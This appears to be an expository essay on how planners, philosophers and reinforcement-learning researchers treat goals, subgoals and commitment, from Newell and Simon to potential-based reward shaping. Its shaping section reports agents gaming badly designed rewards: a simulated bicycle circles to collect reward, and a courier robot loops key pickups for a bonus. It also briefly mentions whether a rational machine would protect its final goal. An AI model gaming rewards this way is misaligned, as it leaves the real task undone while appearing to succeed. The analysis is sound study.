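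In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) quotes an everyday example from Newell and Simon's 1972 book. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, and his car reduces distance, but it won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one. That is a communication problem, which a telephone can solve, so he makes a call.

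As Anderson points out, someone in this position is now working only on a means to the original goal. The goal itself hasn't changed. The program keeps a list of unfinished goals and returns to each one when it has achieved the one below. But if it checks only the lowest subgoal, it may go on phoning the repair shop after a neighbour has driven the boy to school. An observer might then think that the program valued batteries for their own sake. The General Problem Solver avoided this because only the program itself could change anything in its problems.

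People also use a simpler method called hill climbing, in which they choose whatever step makes the present state more like the goal. Anderson says they are very reluctant to take a path that temporarily leads away from the goal. A courier robot that used only hill climbing would wait outside the locked office, much as James's iron filings stick to the card, because going downstairs would take it further from the desk. With means–ends analysis, the robot would go downstairs for the key, because lacking the key is another difference it has to remove.

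There is some evidence that people set subgoals in this way. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, players move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One person thinking aloud said that disk 4 had to go to peg 3, but disk 3 was in the way. Disk 3 had to go to peg 2, but disk 1 was in the way there, so disk 1 had to move first. Anderson reports that the time people take to make a move correlates strongly with the number of subgoals they have to set before it.

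Anderson describes Newell's view that routine activity differs from solving a new problem only in requiring less search, because practice teaches people which operators apply. When something unexpected happens, they start searching again. Tolman had similarly suggested that in walking, the intermediate aim fades with practice and seems to return on rough ground.

George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram made goal tests the basis of a general psychology in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). They thought behaviour consists of loops in which a person tests a condition, acts if it doesn't hold, and tests again. Someone hammering a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes if it isn't, and stops when it is. Perry's thermostat works like this too, but Miller and his colleagues put loops inside other loops. Each strike involves lifting the hammer and bringing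 it down, and each movement has its own test. A person with a tired arm may stop early, but the test for whether the nail is flush stays the same.

### What subgoals save

Suppose a problem takes 12 steps and offers three choices at each. A program that tries every sequence may have to examine

$$3^{12} = 531{,}441$$

of them. Now suppose it knows three correct intermediate states, which it should reach after steps 3, 6 and 9. It then has four short searches, each with $3^3 = 27$ sequences, and examines at most $4 \times 27 = 108$. Without the subgoals, the numbers of choices in the four stretches multiply. With them, the program only has to add up the four searches.

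The reduction in search is so large that intermediate states help even if the program guesses wrong many times. If it had to try a thousand sets of states to find a correct one, it would examine at most 108,000 sequences. The reduction is smaller when the states are unevenly spaced. If the three known states come after steps 1, 2 and 3, the last stretch has nine steps, and the total rises to $3 + 3 + 3 + 3^9 = 19{,}692$.

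Somebody also has to supply the intermediate states, unless the program can learn them from rewards or derive them from the goal. Lipovetzky and Geffner derive them from the goal in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*. They define a measure of a problem's difficulty, called width, and a search whose running time grows exponentially with it. The simplest version of the search discards every new state that doesn't make some fact true for the first time. In many of the domains that researchers use to compare planners, the width is small when the goal is a single fact, such as one block being on top of another. When a goal combines several facts, they use the same search to split it into subgoals and achieve each one.

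### How subgoals mislead

Achieving the facts one at a time can go wrong. Gerald Sussman described the standard example in the 1970s, in a doctoral thesis about a program that repaired its own plans. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the program can move only one block at a time.

Suppose the program starts with the subgoal of putting A on B. C is in the way, so the program moves C to the table and then puts A on B. Now it needs to put B on C, but A is on top of B. It has to take A off, which undoes the first subgoal, put B on C, and then put A back on B.

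Starting with B on C is worse. Both blocks are free, so the program puts B on C immediately. But C is still on A, so the program has to move B and then C to the table before it can put A on B. This undoes B on C, so it has to take A off, put B on C and put A on B again.

| Procedure | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Finish A on B first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| Finish B on C first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
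| Mix the two | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The best plan takes a step towards putting A on B, puts B on C, and then puts A on B. A program that completes one subgoal before it starts the next cannot find this plan.

Forbidding the program to undo anything it has achieved doesn't help. If it reaches its first subgoal by the shortest route, it gets stuck whichever subgoal it chose. The programmer wants both parts of the tower in place at the end, but the rule also requires the first part to stay in place from the moment it is achieved. A program that has put A on B therefore can't take A off again, even though it must do so to finish the tower.

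Many later planners avoided the problem by leaving steps unordered until there was a reason to order them, for example because one step would undo what another needed.

Richard Korf asked in 1987 when it is safe to take subgoals one after another. He called a set of subgoals serialisable if there is some order in which a solver can always achieve them without undoing any already achieved. Sussman's two subgoals are not serialisable, because a solver may put B on C while C is still on A. The solver can avoid this by first achieving a third subgoal, that C is on the table. It can then build the tower from the bottom up without undoing any subgoal.

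For some problems, nobody knows a convenient set of subgoals like this. People who solve a Rubik's cube usually place some of the pieces and then have to disturb them to place the rest. They learn sequences of turns that put the earlier pieces back by the end. Someone who saw the cube halfway through such a sequence might think they had given up on the pieces already placed.

### Planning by levels

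Another way to choose subgoals is to solve a simplified version of the problem first. Earl Sacerdoti's program ABSTRIPS (1974), which planned errands for a robot, ranked preconditions by how hard they were to bring about. It first made a plan that satisfied only the hardest ones, then brought back the easier ones level by level, adding steps where needed.

Suppose the courier's office has a north door and a south door, and the robot's first plan leaves out locks. It uses the north door, which is nearer. The next level of planning includes the locks. If the key to the north door is in the caretaker's room, the robot adds a trip downstairs to get it and keeps the rest of the plan. If the only key is inside the office, adding steps won't make the plan work, so the robot has to go back up a level and choose the south door.

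Ignoring preconditions never makes a workable plan unworkable, so if the simplified problem has no solution, the real one has none either, and the program can stop. But a plan for the simplified problem may fail in the real one, as the plan to use the north door did.

Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang described the condition that rules out such failures and called it the downward refinement property. It holds when, for every solvable problem, a planner can turn any abstract plan into a full one by adding steps without changing the abstract ones. In the courier's building, it would hold if the robot could always reach the key to each door from outside. The planner would then never have to go back up a level, so it would get the full saving from its subgoals.

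Most real problems lack that guarantee. Planners that use simplified problems once worked mainly by filling in an abstract plan. Most now search the real problem from the start and use the simplified one only to estimate how far each state is from the goal. A wrong estimate wastes some search, but the planner has no abstract plan to abandon.

### What failure changes

In all these programs, failure at a lower level can change the plan at a higher one. When the General Problem Solver can't achieve a subgoal, it returns to the goal that produced it and tries another operator. ABSTRIPS looks for another abstract plan. Neither program changes its goal test. The language of STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971, makes this separation between goal and plan explicit. A problem consists of an initial state, a description of the goal and a set of actions, and the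 planner looks for a sequence of those actions without changing the description.

So the only one of the five kinds of change that these planners undergo is subgoal revision. If they run out of options, they report failure. The user may then accept a lower tower or a later delivery, but it is the user who has changed the goal. (Whether an agent should reconsider a plan that it could still carry out is a separate question.)

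Planners of this kind work toward fixed ends, which Dewey objected to. If the only way to get the boy to nursery school were to buy a new car, a program given only the goal and the available actions would plan to buy one. Telling it to find the cheapest plan wouldn't change this, because every plan that worked would include the car.

### When the method is part of the task

Some planners start from a task to carry out instead of a state to reach. In a hierarchical task network, the designer writes methods that break each task into smaller tasks, until only basic actions remain. The courier's designer might supply one method for "deliver the parcel", which is to collect the key from the caretaker, unlock the door, leave the parcel on the desk and return the key. A sequence of actions is a solution only if the planner can get it by applying these methods to the original task.

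Suppose the window is open and the robot could put the parcel on the desk from outside. A STRIPS planner would accept this solution if the goal specified only the parcel's location. The task network would rule it out because none of its methods uses the window. The means have become part of the objective, just as playing the first movement is part of playing a sonata.

Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau showed in 1994 that task networks can express problems that a STRIPS goal cannot. They also showed that, as a result, no algorithm can decide for every such problem whether it has a solution.

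Designers often write methods only to save search, by telling the planner what usually works, and not because they care how the robot does the job. Such designers would welcome a delivery through the window, which the planner rejects only because they didn't think of it. Designers who wrote the methods for security would object to it. We can't tell which reason the designers had by reading the methods, although some later planners let designers mark the difference by allowing the program to insert its own actions.

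In task networks, the designer makes the approved steps part of the objective before planning begins, and they stay part of it no matter how many plans fail. Task networks therefore don't show that choosing means changes an end.

### Goals that cost too much

A spacecraft may have more things to photograph than it has time or energy for. In 2004 David Smith of NASA described planning problems like this, where the planner has to choose which goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them. In one version, which Menkes van den Briel and his colleagues studied in the same year, each goal $g$ has a value $u(g)$ and each action $a$ has a cost $c(a)$. The planner looks for the plan with the greatest net benefit:

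$$\sum_{g\ \text{achieved}} u(g) \;-\; \sum_{a\ \text{in the plan}} c(a)$$

The planner can't always judge each goal separately. Suppose the courier robot has two parcels for the fifth floor. Each delivery adds 5 to the plan's net benefit, the trip up and back subtracts 6, and opening each door subtracts 1. Delivering one parcel has a net benefit of $5 - 6 - 1 = -2$, but delivering both has a net benefit of $10 - 6 - 2 = 2$. The robot should therefore deliver both, but if one addressee cancels, it should drop the other delivery too.

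Here the cost of the means does decide which goals the robot pursues, but the remaining parcel is still worth 5. An observer sees the agent abandon an aim, as when Dewey's walker turned back at the ditch, and a fixed set of values explains why.

Emil Keyder and Héctor Geffner showed in 2009 how to turn these problems into ordinary ones with a fixed goal. The new goal is to deal with every parcel, either by delivering it or by giving it up at a penalty equal to its value. Delivering both parcels costs 8, giving up both costs 10, and delivering only one costs $7 + 5 = 12$, so the robot delivers both, as before. After the cancellation, delivering the other parcel costs 7 and giving it up costs 5, so the robot gives it up. A planner that drops goals can therefore make the same choices as one that never changes its goal.

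### Goals as sets of constraints

Herbert Simon doubted that there is usually a single goal to keep or change. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), he argued that a decision has to satisfy a set of constraints, and that calling one of them "the goal" is largely arbitrary. The father in the nursery example needs a plan that gets his son to school on time, keeps to the speed limit and doesn't cost too much.

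In *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, Herbert Simon discusses the standard problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. The food someone buys may give us no reason to call low cost the goal and nutrition the constraint, rather than the reverse. Suppose the cheapest diet with 60 grams of protein a day costs £3, and 60 grams is also the most protein that £3 can buy. Someone who wants 60 grams as cheaply as possible will then buy the same food as someone who wants as much protein as possible for at most £3.

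The difference shows when prices change. If every price falls by half, the person minimising cost will buy the same food for £1.50, while the person maximising protein will still spend £3 and get twice as much. So the distinction isn't arbitrary when someone is maximising or minimising something. Herbert Simon's argument is stronger when every condition is a threshold, such as at least 60 grams of protein and at most £3, because then nothing beyond the thresholds matters.

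He thought many organisations work with thresholds. According to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, a firm in his theory treats profit as a constraint. It has to make a minimum profit, and beyond that it gives priority to other goals. Its managers may call profit the goal because they talk about it most, but they would also talk most about a constraint that was hard to meet.

Herbert Simon allowed that constraints can play different parts in a search. People use some to think up options and others to test those options. A father who starts from the need to get his son to school might think of driving, then check whether they would arrive on time. We tend to call the starting point the goal. But another father might start from the nine o'clock deadline, think of everything he could do before then, and check whether any of it gets his son to school. Both fathers could end up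 with the same plan.

This makes some changes of goal harder to identify. If the father learns about a new toll and decides to avoid it, he has either chosen a different means to the same goal or added a constraint to the set that makes up his goal. If he already objected to paying such tolls, the set is the same, and he has only learned which routes satisfy it.

Thresholds can also move during a search. Herbert Simon suggested in 1955 that people raise their standards when they easily find good options and lower them when they don't. For example, a woman looking for a flat at no more than £800 a month may raise her limit to £900 after seeing twenty flats that cost more. Unlike the planners, she changes her test for success when she fails to meet it. She may still mind paying an extra £100 as much as before. If she chose £800 because she expected to find something at that price, she has corrected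 a belief about the market without changing her preferences.

### Subgoals from language models

Recent planners often get their subgoals from a language model, which can propose steps for a task that nobody has described in a formal language. How good these subgoals have to be depends on the task. *SCOPE* (2025) compares two kinds of subgoals in TextCraft, a text game in which an agent makes items out of other items. Some came from a language model, and others were derived from demonstrations by a fixed rule, which set a new subgoal each time the demonstrator finished an intermediate item. The language model's subgoals were harder to interpret, but the rule's raised the success rate by only 2 percent.

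The quality of subgoals matters more in longer and more difficult tasks. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) compares subgoals that a planner predicts from an instruction with perfect ones that the researchers supply. At the longest distances from the goal, poor subgoals seemed to limit performance more than the planning procedure did. But at the four longest distances in a set of tasks with cubes, the planner with predicted subgoals matched or beat another planner with perfect ones. Training the first planner had also improved its model of its actions' effects, which apparently made up for the imperfect subgoals.

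Small language models can be poor at this task without help. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) tested OpenPangu-7B on simulated household tasks. Only 31 percent of the relations between objects in the model's subgoals were correct, but this rose to 72 percent when the researchers enforced a valid format and combined subgoals that agreed across several attempts. Requiring agreement removes random errors but would not remove a mistake the model makes every time.

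A planner that can revise its subgoals can recover from a bad one. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), a language model writes an ordered list of subgoals once, before the agent acts. The subgoals specify what to achieve but not how, so the agent can still change its actions. At each turn, the agent picks a subgoal from the list and reflects on its progress towards it, because the final goal may be many actions away. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts more weight on revising the plan, arguing that agents fail on long web tasks partly because they don't keep monitoring and adapting their plans.

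A fixed list of subgoals has the same weakness as an abstract plan in a building where some keys are out of reach. If the list omits a necessary step, an agent that checks only whether it has met the current subgoal may complete every item without finishing the task. Its instructions would not have changed, but an observer who saw only the result could easily conclude that it had been pursuing a different goal.

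## Keeping or dropping an intention, since 1987

Early planning programs could assume that nothing would change while they worked out what to do. Most agents can't, because new requests arrive while they are still thinking and their plans go out of date, so they have to decide when to keep a plan and when to reconsider it.

The American philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around this problem in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He thought that an intention, unlike a desire, settles what a person will do. Someone who would like to visit her sister on Saturday may go on comparing the visit with other ways to spend the day. Once she intends to go, she stops comparing and starts looking up trains.

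People settle such questions early because they have little time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their later selves, but they settle only part of what they will do. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, explains that these partial plans then raise problems about means and limit which solutions are worth considering. Suppose the courier robot decides in the morning to deliver its parcel at two o'clock. It still has to work out how to get into the office, and it can ignore any option that would keep it elsewhere at two.

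A chosen means also filters options. If the robot arranges to collect the key from the caretaker at a quarter to two, it can't also agree to meet a visitor at the front gate then. If it had chosen to pick up a spare key near the gate, it could have done both. The choice of key therefore determines whether the robot can adopt a second end, although the delivery is worth as much as before.

Bratman thought a person can aim at something without intending it. In one of his examples, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. She knows the games are linked so she can't hit both. It makes sense for her to try for both, since this improves her chance of hitting one. But she can't sensibly intend to hit both, because intentions have to fit together into a plan she believes she can carry out.

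### What coherence requires

Bratman's planners also have to make their intentions about means fit their intentions about ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers largely agree that a person violates some requirement if three things are true of her at the same time $t$. She intends an end $E$, she believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a means $M$, and she does not intend $M$. In symbols, the norm forbids

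$$I_t(E) \;\wedge\; B_t\big(E \rightarrow I_t(M)\big) \;\wedge\; \neg I_t(M)$$

where $I_t$ stands for what she intends and $B_t$ for what she believes.

The wording has to be this careful to avoid condemning people who have done nothing wrong. A man who intends to go to Alaska needn't intend to fly there if he can go by sea. A dentist who believes she can't remove a tooth without causing pain needn't intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends to cause pain. But she does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student who knows she will have to submit some final paperwork needn't form the intention to submit it until the time comes.

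As with Kant's principle, a person can also comply with the norm by giving up the end, since the norm forbids only a combination. If the robot intends to make the delivery and believes that it must fetch the key to do so, it can either intend to fetch the key or give up its intention to deliver. It can also stop believing that it needs the key, but only if it has evidence of another way in. Dewey's walker complied by giving up the lake. Dropping an end therefore does not break a rule of coherence, which later mattered in arguments about whether a rational machine would protect its final goal.

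### Is there a separate norm for means?

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes a woman who has decided to buy a car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but she says she has no intention of ever making one. There is something wrong with holding these attitudes together, whether or not the car is a good buy.

It is hard to say what is wrong with someone who has an end but does not intend the means, because having an end does not seem to give her a reason to take the means. A man who aims to kill someone doesn't thereby acquire a reason to buy poison. The philosophers John Broome and R. Jay Wallace had tried to avoid implying that he does by saying that rationality forbids only the combination of having an end and not intending the means. Raz answers that buying the poison is one way to avoid that combination, so a reason to avoid the combination would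 still be a reason to buy the poison. A defender of Broome can reply that an act can satisfy a requirement without the requirement favouring that act over the alternative. But she then has to explain what sort of reason favours avoiding the combination without favouring either buying the poison or giving up the end.

Raz locates the fault in how the woman functions and calls it "an executive defect". Her deliberation has not led her from her end to the steps it requires, even if she is better off without the car. But he doubts that this defect is specific to reasoning about means. A teacher who cares about teaching well may be too weak-willed to write comments on his students' essays, and another may be too weak-willed to start caring about teaching well, though he believes he ought to. Dithering can likewise keep people from taking the means to their ends or from adopting an end they know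 they should adopt. Raz concludes that the same standards apply in both cases and that there is no distinct norm of instrumental rationality.

Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, replies that this shows only that the norm is broader than we thought. If we make the same mistake when we fail to take a means as when we fail to adopt an end we recommend to ourselves, we can call both failures to follow our own advice. Such a failure still differs from being wrong about what is valuable, much as an invalid argument differs from one with a false premise.

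One of Sobel's cases supports this separation. You think it would be crazy to go to a party, but you decide to go anyway, and then you forget to bring beer. You have made a practical mistake by your own standards, even though you don't think the end was worth having. Raz could accept this and still say that nothing about the mistake is special to means. So they agree that the woman with the car has made a mistake, but disagree partly about which mistakes belong to the same kind.

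The philosopher Niko Kolodny explored whether coherence matters in itself, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes Raz's objections as special cases of this wider worry. Being coherent is usually useful, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with being incoherent when it does no harm. Bratman (2009), in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, answers that we normally have a reason to govern our own lives, and that a person who intends an end and refuses its means has no clear position from which to do so. But someone torn between two careers doesn't have a clear position either, and we wouldn't usually call her irrational.

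Raz also takes up the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's suggestion that reluctance to take a means may be a sign that the end is bad. The woman may have noticed something wrong with the car without being able to say what. In that case she shouldn't force herself to make an offer. Her reluctance is a reason to reconsider the end, so even a means she hasn't yet taken can lead her to reappraise it.

Taking a means can also change which end someone should pursue. In another of Raz's examples, someone has equally good reasons to see film A and film B. He intends to see A, but if he buys a ticket for B, he then has a better reason to see B. Suppose each film is worth 10 to him and each ticket costs 4. Before he buys a ticket, seeing either film would leave him with $10 - 4 = 6$. Once he has a ticket for B, seeing B gives him 10, while seeing A still gives him 6. He has a better reason to see B because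 the ticket will still get him in, not because he has already spent the money or likes B more than before.

### Commitment in symbols

Computer scientists needed exact rules for when an artificial agent should drop an intention. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed one in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They defined a persistent goal as

$$\text{P-GOAL}(p) = \text{GOAL}(\text{LATER } p) \wedge \text{BEL}(\neg p) \wedge \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(p) \vee \text{BEL}(\Box \neg p),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(\text{LATER } p)\big)$$

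where BEL marks what the agent believes and $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ will never be true. In words, the agent has the goal that $p$ will be true later and believes that $p$ is not true now. Before it drops this goal, it must come to believe either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true.

A robot with a persistent goal of delivering a parcel can't drop the goal just because the stairs are closed or a more attractive errand has come up. Cohen and Levesque called such an agent fanatical. They added a version, which is how a subgoal should behave, in which the agent holds the goal relative to some further condition $q$ and may also drop it on coming to believe that $q$ is false. If $q$ is "the dispatcher wants the parcel delivered", the robot may drop the goal when it learns that the dispatcher has cancelled the delivery.

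Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff compared three rules for when an agent drops an intention in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991; BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes that success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or until it no longer has the goal.

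Suppose the robot has collected the key and is on its way to the office when the dispatcher cancels the parcel's delivery by radio. In a second version, a clerk also takes the parcel from the robot's gripper and shreds it.

| Commitment | Cancelled by radio | Cancelled and shredded |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Delivers the parcel | Keeps trying to deliver it |
| Single-minded | Delivers the parcel | Stops |
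| Open-minded | Stops if it no longer has the goal of delivering | Stops |

The single-minded robot delivers a parcel that nobody wants, because the cancellation did not make delivery impossible. The robot is only following its designers' rule about when to stop, though to an observer it would look as if delivery had become an end in itself.

Whether the open-minded robot stops after the radio message depends on whether the delivery was its final end or only a way of carrying out the dispatcher's orders. Rao and Georgeff's rule determines what happens to the intention once the robot drops the goal, but not when the robot should drop it.

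### Bold and cautious agents

These rules also leave open how often an agent should check whether its plan is still good. Checking takes time, and the world may change again while the agent is thinking. In 1988 Bratman worked with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack on a design in which an agent filters out new options that conflict with its plans, unless they look important enough to override the filter. A courier built this way would ignore most requests on its way to the office but respond to a fire alarm.

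Pollack and Marc Ringuette built Tileworld to test such designs and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). In this simulated grid, an agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles while objects appear and disappear. The experimenter controls how fast the world changes and how the agent decides when to deliberate.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation to compare bold agents, which finished each plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsidered their plans at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly and planning took little time, but they lost this advantage as planning took longer.

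How often an agent should replan depends partly on how long planning takes. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after $2 + 10 = 12$ units. The cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after $10 \times (2 + 1) = 30$. If the hole vanishes after five steps, the cautious agent avoids five useless steps, but its four extra plans have taken eight units. If a plan takes only 0.1 units, those four plans take 0.4, and caution is well worth the extra time.

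A bold agent can take a middle course by watching for particular events, such as its hole disappearing, and planning again only when one occurs. Kinny and Georgeff found that such agents did better than agents that ignored these events.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles, and earned more points for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination (7,854 in all). Agents with stronger commitment tended to score higher.

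The advantage was largest at intermediate speeds. On Pollack's scale of how fast the world changed, the test statistic for the difference between the most and least committed agents was 1.1 at speed 1, 7.0 at speed 20 and 0.7 at speed 60. Only the middle figure is statistically significant. (The statistic measures how clearly the scores differ rather than by how much, and Pollack says the difference itself was "not enormous".)

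Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects of speed. In a slow world the agent has time to think about everything, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking does more harm, but so does ignoring a good opportunity, because the agent will complete fewer tasks and each one matters more. At the highest speed both agents failed at nearly everything. Unlike Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, her most committed agent never did significantly worse than its rival, perhaps because her agents had more to think about each time they reconsidered.

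In all these experiments, the agents scored points by the same rules throughout. The most committed agent valued good opportunities no less than the cautious agent did, but it passed them up because it rarely stopped to consider them.

### Forming a new goal

An agent that drops a goal also needs something to do next. In goal-driven autonomy, the next goal can come from an unexpected event. Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha developed this approach around 2010 with a program that controlled ships in a naval simulation. The agent predicts what it should observe if its plan is working. When it observes something else, it looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response and decides whether to pursue that goal now, later or not at all.

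Suppose the courier expects a dry corridor but finds water on the floor. It infers that a pipe has burst and forms the goal of telling the caretaker. It then postpones the delivery, because the water does more damage every minute and the parcel can wait. An ordinary planner would notice the water only if it blocked the way, and would then look for another route to the office.

If the robot comes back and delivers the parcel, it has only interrupted that goal. If it abandons the delivery for good, the caretaker's errand has replaced it. But the robot forms the new goal by a rule, such as "report anything that may damage the building", which its designers may have written before it set out. If that rule stays fixed, we can describe the robot as having had two aims all along, one of which required no action until the pipe burst. The robot would acquire a new final end only if an event changed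 the rules by which it forms and ranks goals.

A version of the same problem arises inside some neural networks. In *When to Re-Plan*, Chadha (2026) studied how long a subgoal should last in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network that works on a puzzle by repeatedly updating its internal state instead of writing out its reasoning. A slow part of the network guides a fast part. Chadha had the slow part issue a subgoal, a direction for the fast part's state to move in, and varied the number of steps before the next subgoal replaced it.

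The network trained on puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Chadha measured its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the right answers. The loss was 1.640 without subgoals, 1.674 with a new subgoal at every step, and 1.638 with a new one every two steps. It fell to 1.544 when each subgoal lasted three steps, and stayed between 1.544 and 1.590 for subgoals lasting up to eight steps. Chadha concludes that changing subgoals too often does more harm than keeping them too long.

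The evidence for this is weaker than those figures suggest. When Chadha repeated the three-step version with five random starting points, the loss averaged 1.595, and the worst run's loss of 1.662 was higher than the loss without any subgoals. Losses typically varied by 0.045 between runs, about as much as the average improvement and more than the harm from changing subgoals at every step. These losses also come from the training puzzles. On a separate set, subgoals reduced the loss only from 2.316 to 2.308, about a third of one percent.

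Chadha also varied how strongly training rewarded the fast part for moving in the direction of the subgoal. At twice the best strength, in single runs with a different training set-up, the loss was 1.327 with subgoals and 1.227 without them. Replacing the learned directions with random ones lowered the loss to 1.230, so the extra machinery did not cause the increase. Chadha attributes it to a pull towards following subgoals, which made the network worse at solving the puzzle.

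## Rewarding subgoals in reinforcement learning, since 1993

Chadha's puzzle network did worse when training rewarded it too strongly for following its subgoals. Researchers in reinforcement learning had met a similar problem in the 1990s. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent may take a very long time to reach it even once, so designers are tempted to reward steps along the way.

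### Reward and value

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that runs a factory machine and tries to lower the temperature when it gets too high, because in its experience very high temperatures lead to punishment. A moderate temperature brings no reward, so the agent values it only as a means.

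The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward for the next action, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps when it comes one step later.

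Suppose the courier robot's key now hangs beside the office door. Picking it up takes one step and earns no reward. Opening the door takes the next step, completes the delivery and earns a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plan has a value of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Holding the key has a value of 10, because the delivery is then only one step away, but the robot gets no reward for holding it.

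The robot can learn these values by Q-learning, a common method that keeps an estimate for each action in each situation. After each action, the robot moves that action's estimate towards the reward it has just received plus 0.9 times its best estimate for the new situation. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and move halfway each time. On the first trip, the estimate for opening the door rises to 5, but the estimate for picking up the key stays at 0, because the estimate for opening the door was still 0 when the robot picked up the key. The estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25 on the second trip and 4.5 on the third, and gradually approaches 9.

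Value thus spreads backwards from the delivery to the key. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, compare this to how animals come to treat predictors of food as rewards, as Wolfe's chimpanzees did with poker chips.

The same rule lowers the values if the dispatcher stops rewarding deliveries. After the first unrewarded trip, the estimate for opening the door drops from 10 to 5, but the estimate for picking up the key is still 9. The robot would therefore fail a devaluation test at first, even though the key has never had any value of its own.

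### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent observed how far the bicycle was leaning, how far the handlebars had turned and how fast both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how much to shift its weight. In the version that Randløv describes, the agent received only a punishment for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

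The researchers also wanted the bicycle to reach a target, so they rewarded the agent for driving towards it but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that took it towards the target, without being punished for the rest.

Adding rewards of this kind is called shaping, after the way animal trainers reward each step towards a full performance. The courier shows when it goes wrong. Suppose the designer adds a bonus $b$ each time the robot picks up the key, and the robot can also drop the key, which takes one step and pays nothing. Delivering the parcel is now worth $b + 9$. Picking up the key and dropping it for ever pays $b$ on every other step, which is worth

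$$b + 0.81b + 0.81^2b + \dots = \frac{b}{1 - 0.81} = \frac{b}{0.19}$$

The loop is worth more than the delivery once the bonus $b$ exceeds about 2.11. With a bonus of 2, delivering is worth 11 and looping about 10.5, so the robot delivers. With a bonus of 3, delivering is worth 12 and looping about 15.8, so it never delivers. If the robot discounts the future less, a smaller bonus is enough to stop it delivering. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 0.20.

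The robot's aims did not change while it learned. The designer gave it a second end at the start by rewarding it for fetching keys, which was supposed to matter only as a means. An observer might wrongly think that practice had turned the means into an end.

Giving the bonus only once would stop the loop, but the robot could still choose the wrong plan. Suppose a clerk can let the robot in just as quickly, and a delivery by this route earns a reward of 11 because the key stays on its hook. This plan is worth $0.9 \times 11 = 9.9$, which is more than using the key is worth without a bonus. But with a single bonus of 3, using the key is worth 12, so the robot ignores the clerk.

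### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids both problems. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to a new state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential, and it has to pay when it moves back. If it passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, its bonuses are worth

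$$\begin{aligned}
&[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})] \\
&= \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)
\end{aligned}$$

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the task ends in a state with a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true if the task goes on forever, because $\gamma^n$ shrinks towards 0 when $\gamma$ is below 1. The remaining term depends only on where the agent starts, so the bonuses change the value of every plan from that state by the same amount, and the best plan stays the same.

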